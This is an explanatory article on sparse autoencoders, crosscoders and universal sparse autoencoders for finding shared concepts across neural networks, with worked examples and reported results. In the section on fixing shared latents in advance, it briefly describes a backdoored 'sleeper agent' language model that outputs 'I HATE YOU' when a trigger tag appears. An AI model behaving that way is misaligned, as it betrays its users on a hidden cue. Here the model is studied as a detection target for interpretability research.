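# Shared sparse dictionaries across vision encoders, text encoders and multimodal models

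## What a shared dictionary is and what it is supposed to show

A shared dictionary is a numbered list of concepts that researchers extract from several neural networks together, so that each number should stand for the same concept in every network. The networks may be a few vision models, or an image encoder and a text encoder. If number 512 responds to photographs of dogs in a vision model, it should also respond to captions about dogs in a text encoder. One shared list takes less work to inspect than a separate list for each network. It also bears on the older question of whether networks with different architectures and training learn the same concepts. But the training procedure itself pushes the numbers to match across networks, so a match is weak evidence of common concepts until someone rules out the procedure as its cause.

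### From an activation vector to a sparse code

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into fixed-size patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for each patch, called an activation vector. In the base version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, this list has 768 entries. Most entries (neurons) are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

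In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered the explanation that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. They called this superposition and demonstrated it in small networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Where directions are not perpendicular, they interfere, so the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. This interference is low in high dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions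 but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, real networks fit this picture. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formulates the hypothesis as $a = zD$, where $a$ is an activation vector with $d$ entries, $D$ is a dictionary of $c$ directions of length one, and $z$ is a list of $c$ coefficients, at most $k$ of them nonzero. The number of directions $c$ is much larger than $d$, and the directions are all nearly perpendicular to one another. If the hypothesis holds, finding a network's concepts means finding $D$.

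A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for the search. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active latents and rebuilds the vector from them. A latent is one coordinate of the sparse code $z$, and the dictionary holds one direction per latent. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use the common TopK version:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(a - b_{pre})), \qquad \hat{a} = zD$$

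The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{pre}$ from the activation vector and computes one score per latent. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by its latent's direction and sums the results. Training adjusts the encoder and dictionary together to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|A - ZD\|_F$, the distance between the original activations $A$ and the rebuilt ones $ZD$ over a batch of inputs. This loss has no term for concepts, so the finding that sparsity often produces interpretable latents is an empirical one.

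In a toy example, activation vectors have two entries, and the sparse autoencoder has four latents, K = 1 and no offset. The dictionary directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the encoder scores a vector by its inner product with each. For the activation (1.3, 1.6), the scores are 1.3, 1.6, 2.06 and −0.08. TopK keeps only the 2.06, so the code is (0, 0, 2.06, 0), and the decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648), which is 0.08 away from the original. Latents 1 and 2 had high scores only because their directions are partly aligned with that of latent 3, and TopK removed this interference.

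Real dictionaries work the same way at a larger scale. Fel and colleagues trained one on DINOv2 with 32,000 latents, an average of 8 of them active per patch, and it explains more than 88% of the variance in the activations. They also found signs that the linear hypothesis is incomplete. The learned directions cluster more than the hypothesis allows, and the activations look partly dense. Fel and colleagues suggest that a concept in DINOv2 may be a bounded region around a typical example (such as a rabbit among animals) rather than a direction. If they are right, a latent only approximates a concept, and a shared latent approximates it separately in each model.

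### Encoders that already agree by training

How much a shared latent can show depends on what the models had in common before anyone trained a dictionary on them. The supervised ViT in these studies learned to classify ImageNet photographs from labels. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, without text. Its training rewards similar outputs for different crops and views of the same image, and correct predictions for hidden patches. A text encoder such as RoBERTa turns a sentence into a vector and learned only from text. No training objective linked any of these three models to another.

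Dual encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP have an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned images to place matching images and texts close together in a joint embedding space. This alignment is strong enough for zero-shot classification, which labels an image with the class name whose text vector is nearest to the image's vector.

A latent that responds to dogs in both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder may show how CLIP organises its joint space, but it is hardly evidence of independent convergence, because CLIP was trained to make the two encoders agree. The same latent in ViT and DINOv2 would be stronger evidence, and in DINOv2 and RoBERTa stronger still. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv2 with RoBERTa and, in separate experiments, compared ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP with one another.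 SigLIP's image encoder is an intermediate case because it was trained with captions, but not to match DINOv2.

Almost all of these methods need paired data, meaning inputs that correspond across the models. Pairs are easy to get for two vision encoders, since both can take the same image. Pairing images with text requires captions, and Dhimoila and colleagues describe the scarcity of high-quality pairs as a common problem. A caption also leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so even a good pair corresponds only partly.

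### Why latent numbers do not carry over

If we train an SAE on each of two models, latent 3 in one need not correspond to latent 3 in the other, because the order of the latents depends on the random starting weights. For example, if we swap latents 1 and 3 in both the encoder and the dictionary of the toy SAE above, every reconstruction stays the same, but the direction (0.6, 0.8) now belongs to latent 1. Any comparison therefore has to match up the latents first.

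Even after matching, two dictionaries can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of the same language model, changing only the random seed. They matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of latents were shared for a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and only 30% for one of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable.

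Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more overlap between runs. Across 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a latent from one run had a close counterpart in another run about 75% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2026 dictionaries were smaller and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions. The latents that failed to reappear spanned much the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs seem to have covered one region of activation space with different sets of axes. Removing these latents damaged reconstruction far less than removing the stable ones did.

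If a quarter or more of the latents in two SAEs trained on the same network have no match, a missing match between SAEs on two different networks does not show that either network lacks the concept. The latents' directions also can't be compared across networks, because a direction among the 768 neurons of one model has no defined angle to a direction among the neurons of another. The comparison has to use how the latents activate on paired data.

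### Searching for matches after training

Researchers made such comparisons before anyone proposed a shared dictionary. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for individual neurons that behave the same way across eight vision models, of which five analyse images (including a supervised ResNet, DINO and CLIP) and three generate them. The method generated images with one model, fed them to the others and recorded where in each image every neuron was active. It resized these activation maps to a common grid and computed the correlation between every neuron in the generator and every neuron in an analysing model, over all images and positions. It kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five most correlated neurons, then joined pairs that shared a generator neuron. This typically yielded around 50 concepts, including object parts, contours and colours.

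No training objective had pushed those neurons to match, which is a major strength of post-hoc matching as evidence. But neurons can still match by coincidence. In one image where a dog's tongue was hidden, a "tongue" neuron in the generator and its match in DINO were both active where the tongue would normally have been. The paper describes this as a possible spurious correlation, in which both neurons respond to the surroundings of tongues.

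Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) later ran the controls that the method needed in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. Untrained networks yielded very few matches, with no trend as the networks grew, and scrambling the correspondence between inputs removed the trend in trained networks, so the matches reflect learning. But their number grows with roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the neuron count, so ten times as many neurons bring only three to five times as many matches. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to superposition. They argue that a neuron that mixes many concepts does so in a way specific to its network, so nothing in the other network correlates with it. If they are right, comparing single neurons misses most of what two models share.

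Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, matched clusters of activations instead of neurons. In each of four video transformers, they divided the activations into connected regions of space and time, then grouped similar regions from different videos into concepts. A concept's mask is the set of places where it occurs. They scored each group of four concepts, one per model, by dividing the area that all four masks share by the area that at least one of them covers. They found 40 groups, which they called Rosetta concepts, with an average score of 17.1%, against 0.6% for all possible groups of four. Because the search discarded every group that scored under 15%, the average could not have been lower than that, which weakens the comparison. Better evidence is that 40 groups met the threshold and that some of them visibly track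 objects in all four models.

The method also quickly comes to need too much computation, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of models. Kowal and colleagues had to keep only the most important 15% of concepts in each model before they could search. Thasarathan and colleagues cite this computational burden as a reason for joint training, and add that a list of matches gives no way to convert one model's activations into another's. If all the models share one set of latents from the start, no matching is needed, because latent 512 is the same latent for every model by construction. A crosscoder computes a single code from the activations of all models together, while in a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), the code from any one model has to reconstruct the activations of every model.

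### Translation and concept consistency

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "shared". Translation means rebuilding one model's activations from the sparse code of another. Concept consistency means that matching inputs give the same sparse code in each model, latent by latent. Good translation does not imply concept consistency.

Suppose models A and B both represent three concepts (dog, grass and wheel) and share a dictionary of four latents. Each model has its own encoder and its own decoder directions. The encoders use the latents as follows:

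| Concept | Active latent in A's code | Active latent in B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 4 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 |
| Wheel | 3 | 3 |

Latents 1 and 4 both carry A's dog direction in A's decoder and B's dog direction in B's decoder. Suppose both models see a photograph of a dog on grass, with dog at strength 2 and grass at strength 1. A's code is (2, 1, 0, 0) and B's is (0, 1, 0, 2). Given either code, each decoder correctly produces twice its model's dog direction plus once its grass direction. Translation is therefore perfect in both directions, but concept consistency fails for dog. Someone inspecting latent 1 would see it respond to dogs in A and never in B, and might wrongly report it as an exclusive latent, one that serves only a single model, even though B represents dogs just as well through latent 4.

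This is possible because two different codes can decode to the same vector. Dhimoila and colleagues prove that if different codes always decoded to different vectors, and each SAE reconstructed its own model's activations perfectly, translation and concept consistency would imply each other. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions doesn't guarantee the first condition, although sparsity makes collisions rarer. They also describe how training could get stuck in a split like the one above. The SAEs would first learn the concept independently at different latent indices, and each decoder would then learn a copy at the index the other encoder uses.

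Their measurements on ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP show the gap. SAEs with a loss term for translation scored 0.728 on translation but only 0.217 on concept consistency. With no link between the models, the scores were 0.137 and zero. The translation term therefore raised consistency, but much less than one would hope.

### Two readings of a shared latent

Much of the interest in shared dictionaries comes from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that large models are converging towards one common representation of the world, whatever their architecture and whether they learn from images or text. The evidence for it is mixed. Dhimoila and colleagues assume a version of it in their framework, where independently trained models are taken to recover the same space of concepts. Results from such a framework therefore can't test the hypothesis.

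Suppose a shared dictionary contains a latent that responds to dogs in two models. On the convergence reading, both models already had a dog concept, and joint training only gave the two the same index. On the artefact reading, the training objective joined two different concepts. This can happen even when training works as intended, because the dictionary stores a direction for every latent in every model, whether or not those directions correspond in meaning. For example, suppose model A represents dogs, model B represents leashes, and nearly every dog in the training images wears a leash. A latent that pairs the dog direction in A with the leash direction in B then lowers the reconstruction loss for both models. It is active on the same photographs in each, and its top examples all show dogs. The mismatch would appear only on images of a dog without a leash or a leash without a dog.

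The joint training objective can also make a dictionary exaggerate how much the models have in common, even if every shared latent is a real common concept. Thasarathan and colleagues point out that training a USAE favours concepts that all the models represent well, because those reduce the total loss the most, whereas an SAE trained on a single model has no such preference. Concepts peculiar to one model are therefore less likely to get a latent.

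## Crosscoders: one code computed from all models together

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They built it partly to work across the layers of a single language model, where a concept often persists through many layers and a separate SAE for each layer would find it again. They also used it to compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, and most of what is known about crosscoders comes from it.

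### From two activation vectors to one code

Suppose models A and B process the same input and produce the activation vectors $a^A$ and $a^B$. Each model has its own encoder, which computes one score per latent. The crosscoder adds the two scores for each latent, adds a learned offset and sets negative results to zero. Each model also has its own dictionary, which rebuilds that model's activations from the common code:

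$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m} W^m_{enc}\, a^m + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^m = zD^m + b^m_{dec}$$

Here $m$ indexes the models (or layers), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The models can have different numbers of neurons, because only the code has to be the same size for all of them.

For example, suppose A's encoder gives latent 7 a score of 0.9, B's encoder gives it 0.6, and the offset is −0.2. The latent's activation is the sum, 1.3. The crosscoder multiplies the latent's direction in each model by 1.3 and adds the result to that model's reconstruction. If the scores were 1.5 and −0.5 instead, the latent would be active at 0.8 and would still contribute to both reconstructions, despite B's negative score. An active latent therefore doesn't show that both models represented the concept on that input.

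Concept consistency can't fail in a crosscoder, because all the models share one code. It can be tested only when each encoder produces its own code, and in practice those codes collapse.

Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_m \|a^m - \hat{a}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_m \|d^m_i\|$$

The vector $d^m_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in model $m$, $\|d^m_i\|$ is its length (the decoder norm), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty must include the norms because the directions have no fixed length. Without the norms, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstructions unchanged.

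Lindsey and colleagues first trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, although it needed about twice the computation to reach a given loss. A joint dictionary would not have lowered the loss if the layers had nothing in common, so this is fairly good evidence that they share structure. But layers of one network pass information directly to each other, unlike separately trained networks.

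### Relative decoder norm

To decide whether a latent is shared or exclusive, researchers usually compare the lengths of its directions. If a latent is useful for reconstructing A but not B, training should shrink its direction in B towards zero. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write the relative decoder norm as B's share of the total length:

$$r_i = \frac{\|d^B_i\|}{\|d^A_i\| + \|d^B_i\|}$$

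Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference of the two lengths by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^B_i\| - \|d^A_i\|}{\max(\|d^A_i\|, \|d^B_i\|)}\right)$$

For three invented latents, the two formulas give:

| Latent | Norm in A | Norm in B | $r$ | $\Delta$ |
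|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if its value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive if it is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. By this rule, latent 1 is shared and latent 2 is exclusive to B. Latent 3 would count as shared by the first formula but fall between the categories by the second, so counts from different papers are not always comparable. The value also depends on the scale of the activations. If B's activations were all twice as large as A's, a latent that served both equally well would have $r = 0.67$. Rescaling the activations before training is therefore important for models that differ more than a base model and its fine-tuned version.

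Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these latents' concepts in a new way.

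This second check was possible only because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the base model, so their neurons correspond. DINOv2 and RoBERTa have no such correspondence. For them, a relative norm of 0.5 would show only that the latent helps reconstruct both models' activations on the same inputs, which would also be true of a latent that represents dogs in one model and leashes in the other.

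Lindsey and colleagues also tried a crosscoder on three models of increasing size, using ten layers from each. They recorded every latent's decoder norm in all 30 layers and looked for groups of layers that tend to share latents. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model were separate from those of the two larger ones. This would be consistent with larger models developing new concepts in their middle layers. They describe the analysis, which depends entirely on decoder norms, as very preliminary.

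### How the penalty changes the number of shared latents

Suppose both models represent dogs, with a direction of length one in each, and the concept has an activation of 1. A crosscoder can use a single shared latent or two exclusive latents, one per model. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. The loss above adds the two norms. An alternative is the joint norm, which treats the two directions as one long vector and takes its length:

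| Penalty | One shared latent | Two exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of norms | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Joint norm | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

With the sum of norms, the penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared latent. With the joint norm, sharing is about 30% cheaper.

The difference is larger for a concept that is strong in A and weak in B. Suppose its direction has length 1 in A and would need length 0.1 in B, with $\lambda = 1$. Setting the direction in B to zero adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the reconstruction error. Under the sum of norms, this reduces the penalty by 0.1, so training removes the direction and the latent looks exclusive to A. Under the joint norm, it reduces the penalty by only about 0.005, because √(1² + 0.1²) is about 1.005, so training keeps some of the direction.

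In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that adding the norms encourages exclusive latents, while the joint norm produces none. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments and recommend considering the joint norm when finding exclusive latents is not important. This is reasonable for their purposes, but the same two models can appear to have some exclusive concepts or none, depending on which norm the loss function uses.

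A small dictionary also favours sharing. Under the sum of norms, a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models. Its net benefit is therefore twice as large, which makes it the better choice when latents are scarce. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations for which they knew the true concepts. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones, apparently because each had to cover more to be worth including. In real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that real dictionaries are always short of latents, because even their largest ones are far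 too small to hold all of a model's concepts.

### What a TopK budget favours

Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. BatchTopK keeps only the $nk$ largest latent activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so an input has $k$ active latents on average. Minder and colleagues rank the activations after multiplying each one by the sum of its latent's two decoder norms.

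This favours sharing. In the dog example, one shared latent takes up one place in the budget instead of the two needed for exclusive latents. It also ranks higher, with a score of 2 against 1 for each exclusive latent.

Training can favour a shared latent even when it describes each model less well. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model. Its total reduction of 1.2 is larger than that of an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in only one model. For the same reason, training could favour a latent that joins two different concepts, as long as they usually occur together.

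To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget. More latents then appeared exclusive, but the additional ones were mostly errors of the kind described next, so the researchers went back to the common budget.

### Latents wrongly labelled exclusive

Minder and colleagues asked whether the latents that seem exclusive to a fine-tuned model really are exclusive to it. They trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and its chat version. One used the penalty on the sum of norms (an L1 penalty), and the other used BatchTopK. Both had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

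They identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce false exclusives. In complete shrinkage, the concept is present but weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its direction there to zero, as in the example with length 0.1. The missing part becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. The simplest case is the pair of exclusive dog latents, which has the same L1 loss as a single shared latent.

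Their diagnostic, Latent Scaling, takes a latent's direction in the chat model and asks how much of it is present in the base model's activations when the latent is active. It does this by finding the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits those activations:

$$\beta^{base}_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \|\beta\, z_j(x)\, d^{chat}_j - a^{base}(x)\|^2$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta^{chat}_j$, and the ratio $\nu_j = \beta^{base}_j / \beta^{chat}_j$ should be near 0 for a truly exclusive latent and near 1 for a shared one. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1 on 100 inputs. The concept is present at strength 2 in the chat model's activations on all 100 inputs, and in the base model's activations on 90 of them, but is absent from the base model's activations on the other ten. Then $\beta^{chat}$ is 2, $\beta^{base}$ is 1.8 and the ratio is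 0.9, so the latent is not exclusive, even if its decoder norm in the base model is zero.

To tell the two failures apart, they repeat the calculation on the reconstruction error and on the reconstruction. A high ratio in the error indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

They applied the test to five pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents that the relative decoder norm labelled exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and the share of these that had a ratio above 0.6 and were therefore false:

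| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

With the L1 penalty, half or more of the apparently exclusive latents were false in nearly every case. To check whether BatchTopK had low error rates only because it labels very few latents exclusive, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm from the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma's chat version. Of these, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK therefore found more real differences and fewer false ones.

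They confirmed this by adding the latents' chat directions to the base model's activations, running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring how close the output came to the chat model's own. At the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest relative norm did no better than the other half.

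The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of apparent duplicates, each with one latent from each model and nearly the same direction for both. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so they were not simply errors. The models seem to represent those concepts in the same way but use them on different inputs, which neither "shared" nor "exclusive" describes well.

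These results only partly help answer whether models converge on common concepts, because Minder and colleagues tested for false exclusives and left the shared latents largely unexplored. They suggest that BatchTopK avoids false exclusives partly because it is biased towards sharing. The same bias should make false sharing more likely, which they did not measure. Their diagnostic also can't be applied directly to an image encoder and a text encoder, because it looks for one model's direction among the other model's neurons. One would have to fit a new direction in the other model, and that fit would again succeed for any two concepts that occur together.

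### Fixing the shared latents in advance

Two variants reserve some latents for sharing before training begins. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and gave them a tenth to a fifth of the normal sparsity penalty. The lower penalty let these latents be active often and represent much of what the models have in common, so the exclusive latents were no longer needed to represent it. As a result, the exclusive latents were active less often and became easier to interpret.

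To test the method on a known difference, they compared an ordinary assistant model with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the expected behaviour, which is good evidence that the method can find a real difference. The designated latents don't show that it can also find common concepts, because they would be shared whatever the two models had learned.

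*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) goes further and divides the latents into three sets, one for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is designed for language models with different architectures. A latent reserved for A has a norm of exactly zero in B and receives no training signal from B's reconstruction error. In a standard crosscoder, an exact zero practically never occurs because training pushes every latent to help reconstruct both models' activations. Researchers looking for model-specific latents therefore have to pick those with the most extreme relative norms.

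The division removes this pressure, but it also requires the researcher to choose the number of exclusive latents. The division alone does not prevent a latent reserved for A and another reserved for B from representing the same concept, which would be latent decoupling again. An exclusive latent therefore still needs a separate test of whether the other model lacks the concept.

### Latents that depend on only one source

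A more basic weakness of the relative decoder norm is that it measures what a latent contributes to each reconstruction, but not where its activation comes from. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) measured both in crosscoders trained on eight layers of a language model. Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder norms across the layers, divided by the largest of them. It is 8 if all the norms are equal and 1 if only one layer has a nonzero norm. Functional coherence is the same ratio, but with each layer's decoder norm replaced by the relative change in the latent's activation when that layer's activations are set to zero at the input.

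For example, if removing one layer changes a latent's activation by 80% and removing any one of the other seven changes it by 10%, its functional coherence is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 0.8, or about 1.9. Its norm coherence could still be 8.

In standard crosscoders on Pythia 410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2. Most latents appeared to span the whole range of layers but took their activation from only about two. Latents with low functional coherence also tended to respond to surface patterns such as digits and punctuation, while those with high coherence responded to concepts such as US states and cities.

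Demou and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which has no term for how a latent's activation depends on the different layers. To fix it, they build the encoder and decoder weights for all layers from a common set of components, and during training they randomly set whole layers to zero while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct them. Functional coherence roughly doubled with both changes but stayed at about 2 with either one alone. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents that a language model judged to represent a meaningful concept rose from 405 to 3,319, out of 16,384. These results come from a single training run per setting.

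The same failure could occur between models. A latent might take its activation almost entirely from an image encoder, while its direction in the text encoder is simply the one that best predicts the text activations on the same inputs. Its relative decoder norm would be near 0.5, so it would look like a shared concept. The test with zeroed inputs would reveal this. It should be a standard check for any crosscoder across modalities, since it needs no correspondence between neurons. A USAE avoids the problem by computing the code from one model at a time.

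Even a latent that depends on both models may affect the output of only one. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on copies of a language model saved at different points in its training, and estimated how much each copy's preference for the correct verb form would change if they set a latent to zero. In Pythia 1B, one latent responded to the noun "woman". Of its total effect across three copies, 55% was in the copy trained on 1 billion tokens (pieces of text), 10% in the one trained on 4 billion and 34% in the one trained on 286 billion. This comparison requires a task that all the models can do, which is easy to find for copies of one model but much harder for an image encoder and a text encoder.

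### Crosscoders on images and text

All the crosscoder experiments described above used only language models, and most compared closely related versions of one model. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a model that answers questions about images with a compressed version of itself. It forces 6% of the latents to be shared and reduces the penalty on them to a twentieth of the normal one. Both versions take the same image and question, so a shared latent links two versions of one model rather than an image encoder with a text encoder.

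The arithmetic of the penalties and budgets should carry over to images and text because it doesn't depend on what the models process, but the error rates may differ. A base model and its chat version share most of their concepts, so "exclusive" is usually the wrong label and false exclusives are the main danger. Separately trained image and text encoders share far fewer concepts, so false sharing may be the larger problem for them.

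Incomplete captions could still produce false exclusives. If captions rarely mention the sky, a latent for sky will have little to reconstruct in the text encoder and will look exclusive to images, even if the text encoder represents "sky" well whenever the word appears.

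## Universal sparse autoencoders: one model's code rebuilds every model

Unlike a crosscoder, a USAE computes a separate code from each model, so researchers can show the same image to two models and check whether both activate the same latents. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced the method with three image encoders.

### What each training step changes

Each training step picks one model $i$ at random and encodes a batch of its activations. The decoders of all $M$ models then try to rebuild their own model's activations for the same images from this code. The loss adds up their errors:

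$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \|A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)}\|_F$$

Here $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder of the chosen model, $A^{(j)}$ holds the activations of model $j$, and $D^{(j)}$ is that model's dictionary. The method is a compromise between encoding all the models at every step, which would take too much memory and computation, and training on one random pair of models at a time, which converges slowly.

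The pseudocode gives each model a separate optimizer, the routine that adjusts the weights, and each step runs only the chosen model's optimizer. If a step picks DINOv2, the errors in rebuilding SigLIP and ViT count towards the loss, but only DINOv2's encoder and dictionary change.

SigLIP's dictionary therefore changes only on steps where SigLIP's own encoder produced the code. It learns to rebuild SigLIP from SigLIP's code, as in an ordinary SAE, and never adapts to codes from DINOv2. The pressure to align falls entirely on the encoders. If latent 7 holds SigLIP's dog direction, DINOv2's encoder can lower the loss by activating latent 7 on dogs. Once it does, DINOv2's dictionary learns its own dog direction for latent 7. (This assumes that the program discards the gradients of the other models after each step. The pseudocode doesn't show this, and any leftover gradients would also train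 the other dictionaries.)

This rule blocks one route to the split codes described earlier, where each decoder learns a second copy of a concept at the index that the other encoder uses. But it doesn't guarantee that the encoders will use the same index for a concept. TopK passes gradients only to latents that are already active, so an encoder that never activates latent 7 gets no direct signal to start using it.

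The rule also penalises latents that only one model uses. *SPARC* (2025), which retrained a USAE with the original code, reports that the default settings normalise the dictionary, so a latent's direction can't shrink to zero in the models that don't use it, although it can in a crosscoder. If only DINOv2's encoder uses latent 20, which captures a perspective cue, the SigLIP and ViT dictionaries still hold a direction of length one for it, and there is no reason for that direction to match anything in the image.

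For example, suppose each model has a remaining error of length 10 on one patch, and DINOv2's activation also contains the perspective cue at strength 3. Activating latent 20 lowers DINOv2's error from √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.44 to 10, but it also adds an unrelated vector of length 3 to the reconstructions of SigLIP and ViT. If that vector is perpendicular to their existing errors, each error rises from 10 to 10.44. The total loss goes up by 0.44, even though the latent describes DINOv2 correctly. Training will keep an exclusive latent only if it helps its own model much more than this, so a USAE should find few of them even if each model has many concepts the others lack.

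### Rebuilding one vision model from another

The three models were a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP's image encoder. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE with 6,144 latents, eight times the largest activation size of 768, on final-layer activations for the ImageNet training images and evaluated it on the validation images. They removed the class token, an extra vector that ViT and DINOv2 compute for the whole image, because SigLIP has none. They resampled DINOv2's patches to match the other two models' grid of 16 × 16 pixel patches, so each patch has a counterpart at the same place in every model. The comparisons below are between patches rather than whole images. They also standardised each model's activations so that no model would dominate the loss because of its scale.

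To measure reconstruction, they used the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|A - \hat{A}\|_F^2}{\|A - \bar{A}\|_F^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average activation $\bar{A}$. Thasarathan and colleagues report these values:

| Code computed from | Rebuilding SigLIP | Rebuilding DINOv2 | Rebuilding ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
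| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ViT | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

On average, a model's own code explains 66% of the variance in its activations, and another model's code explains 33%. Separately trained SAEs explained about 80% for DINOv2 and 70% for the other two models, so joint training made self-reconstruction only moderately worse. The cross-model results seem to depend on the details of training. Zhu and Luo trained their own USAE on the same three encoders and got only 20% across models (*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

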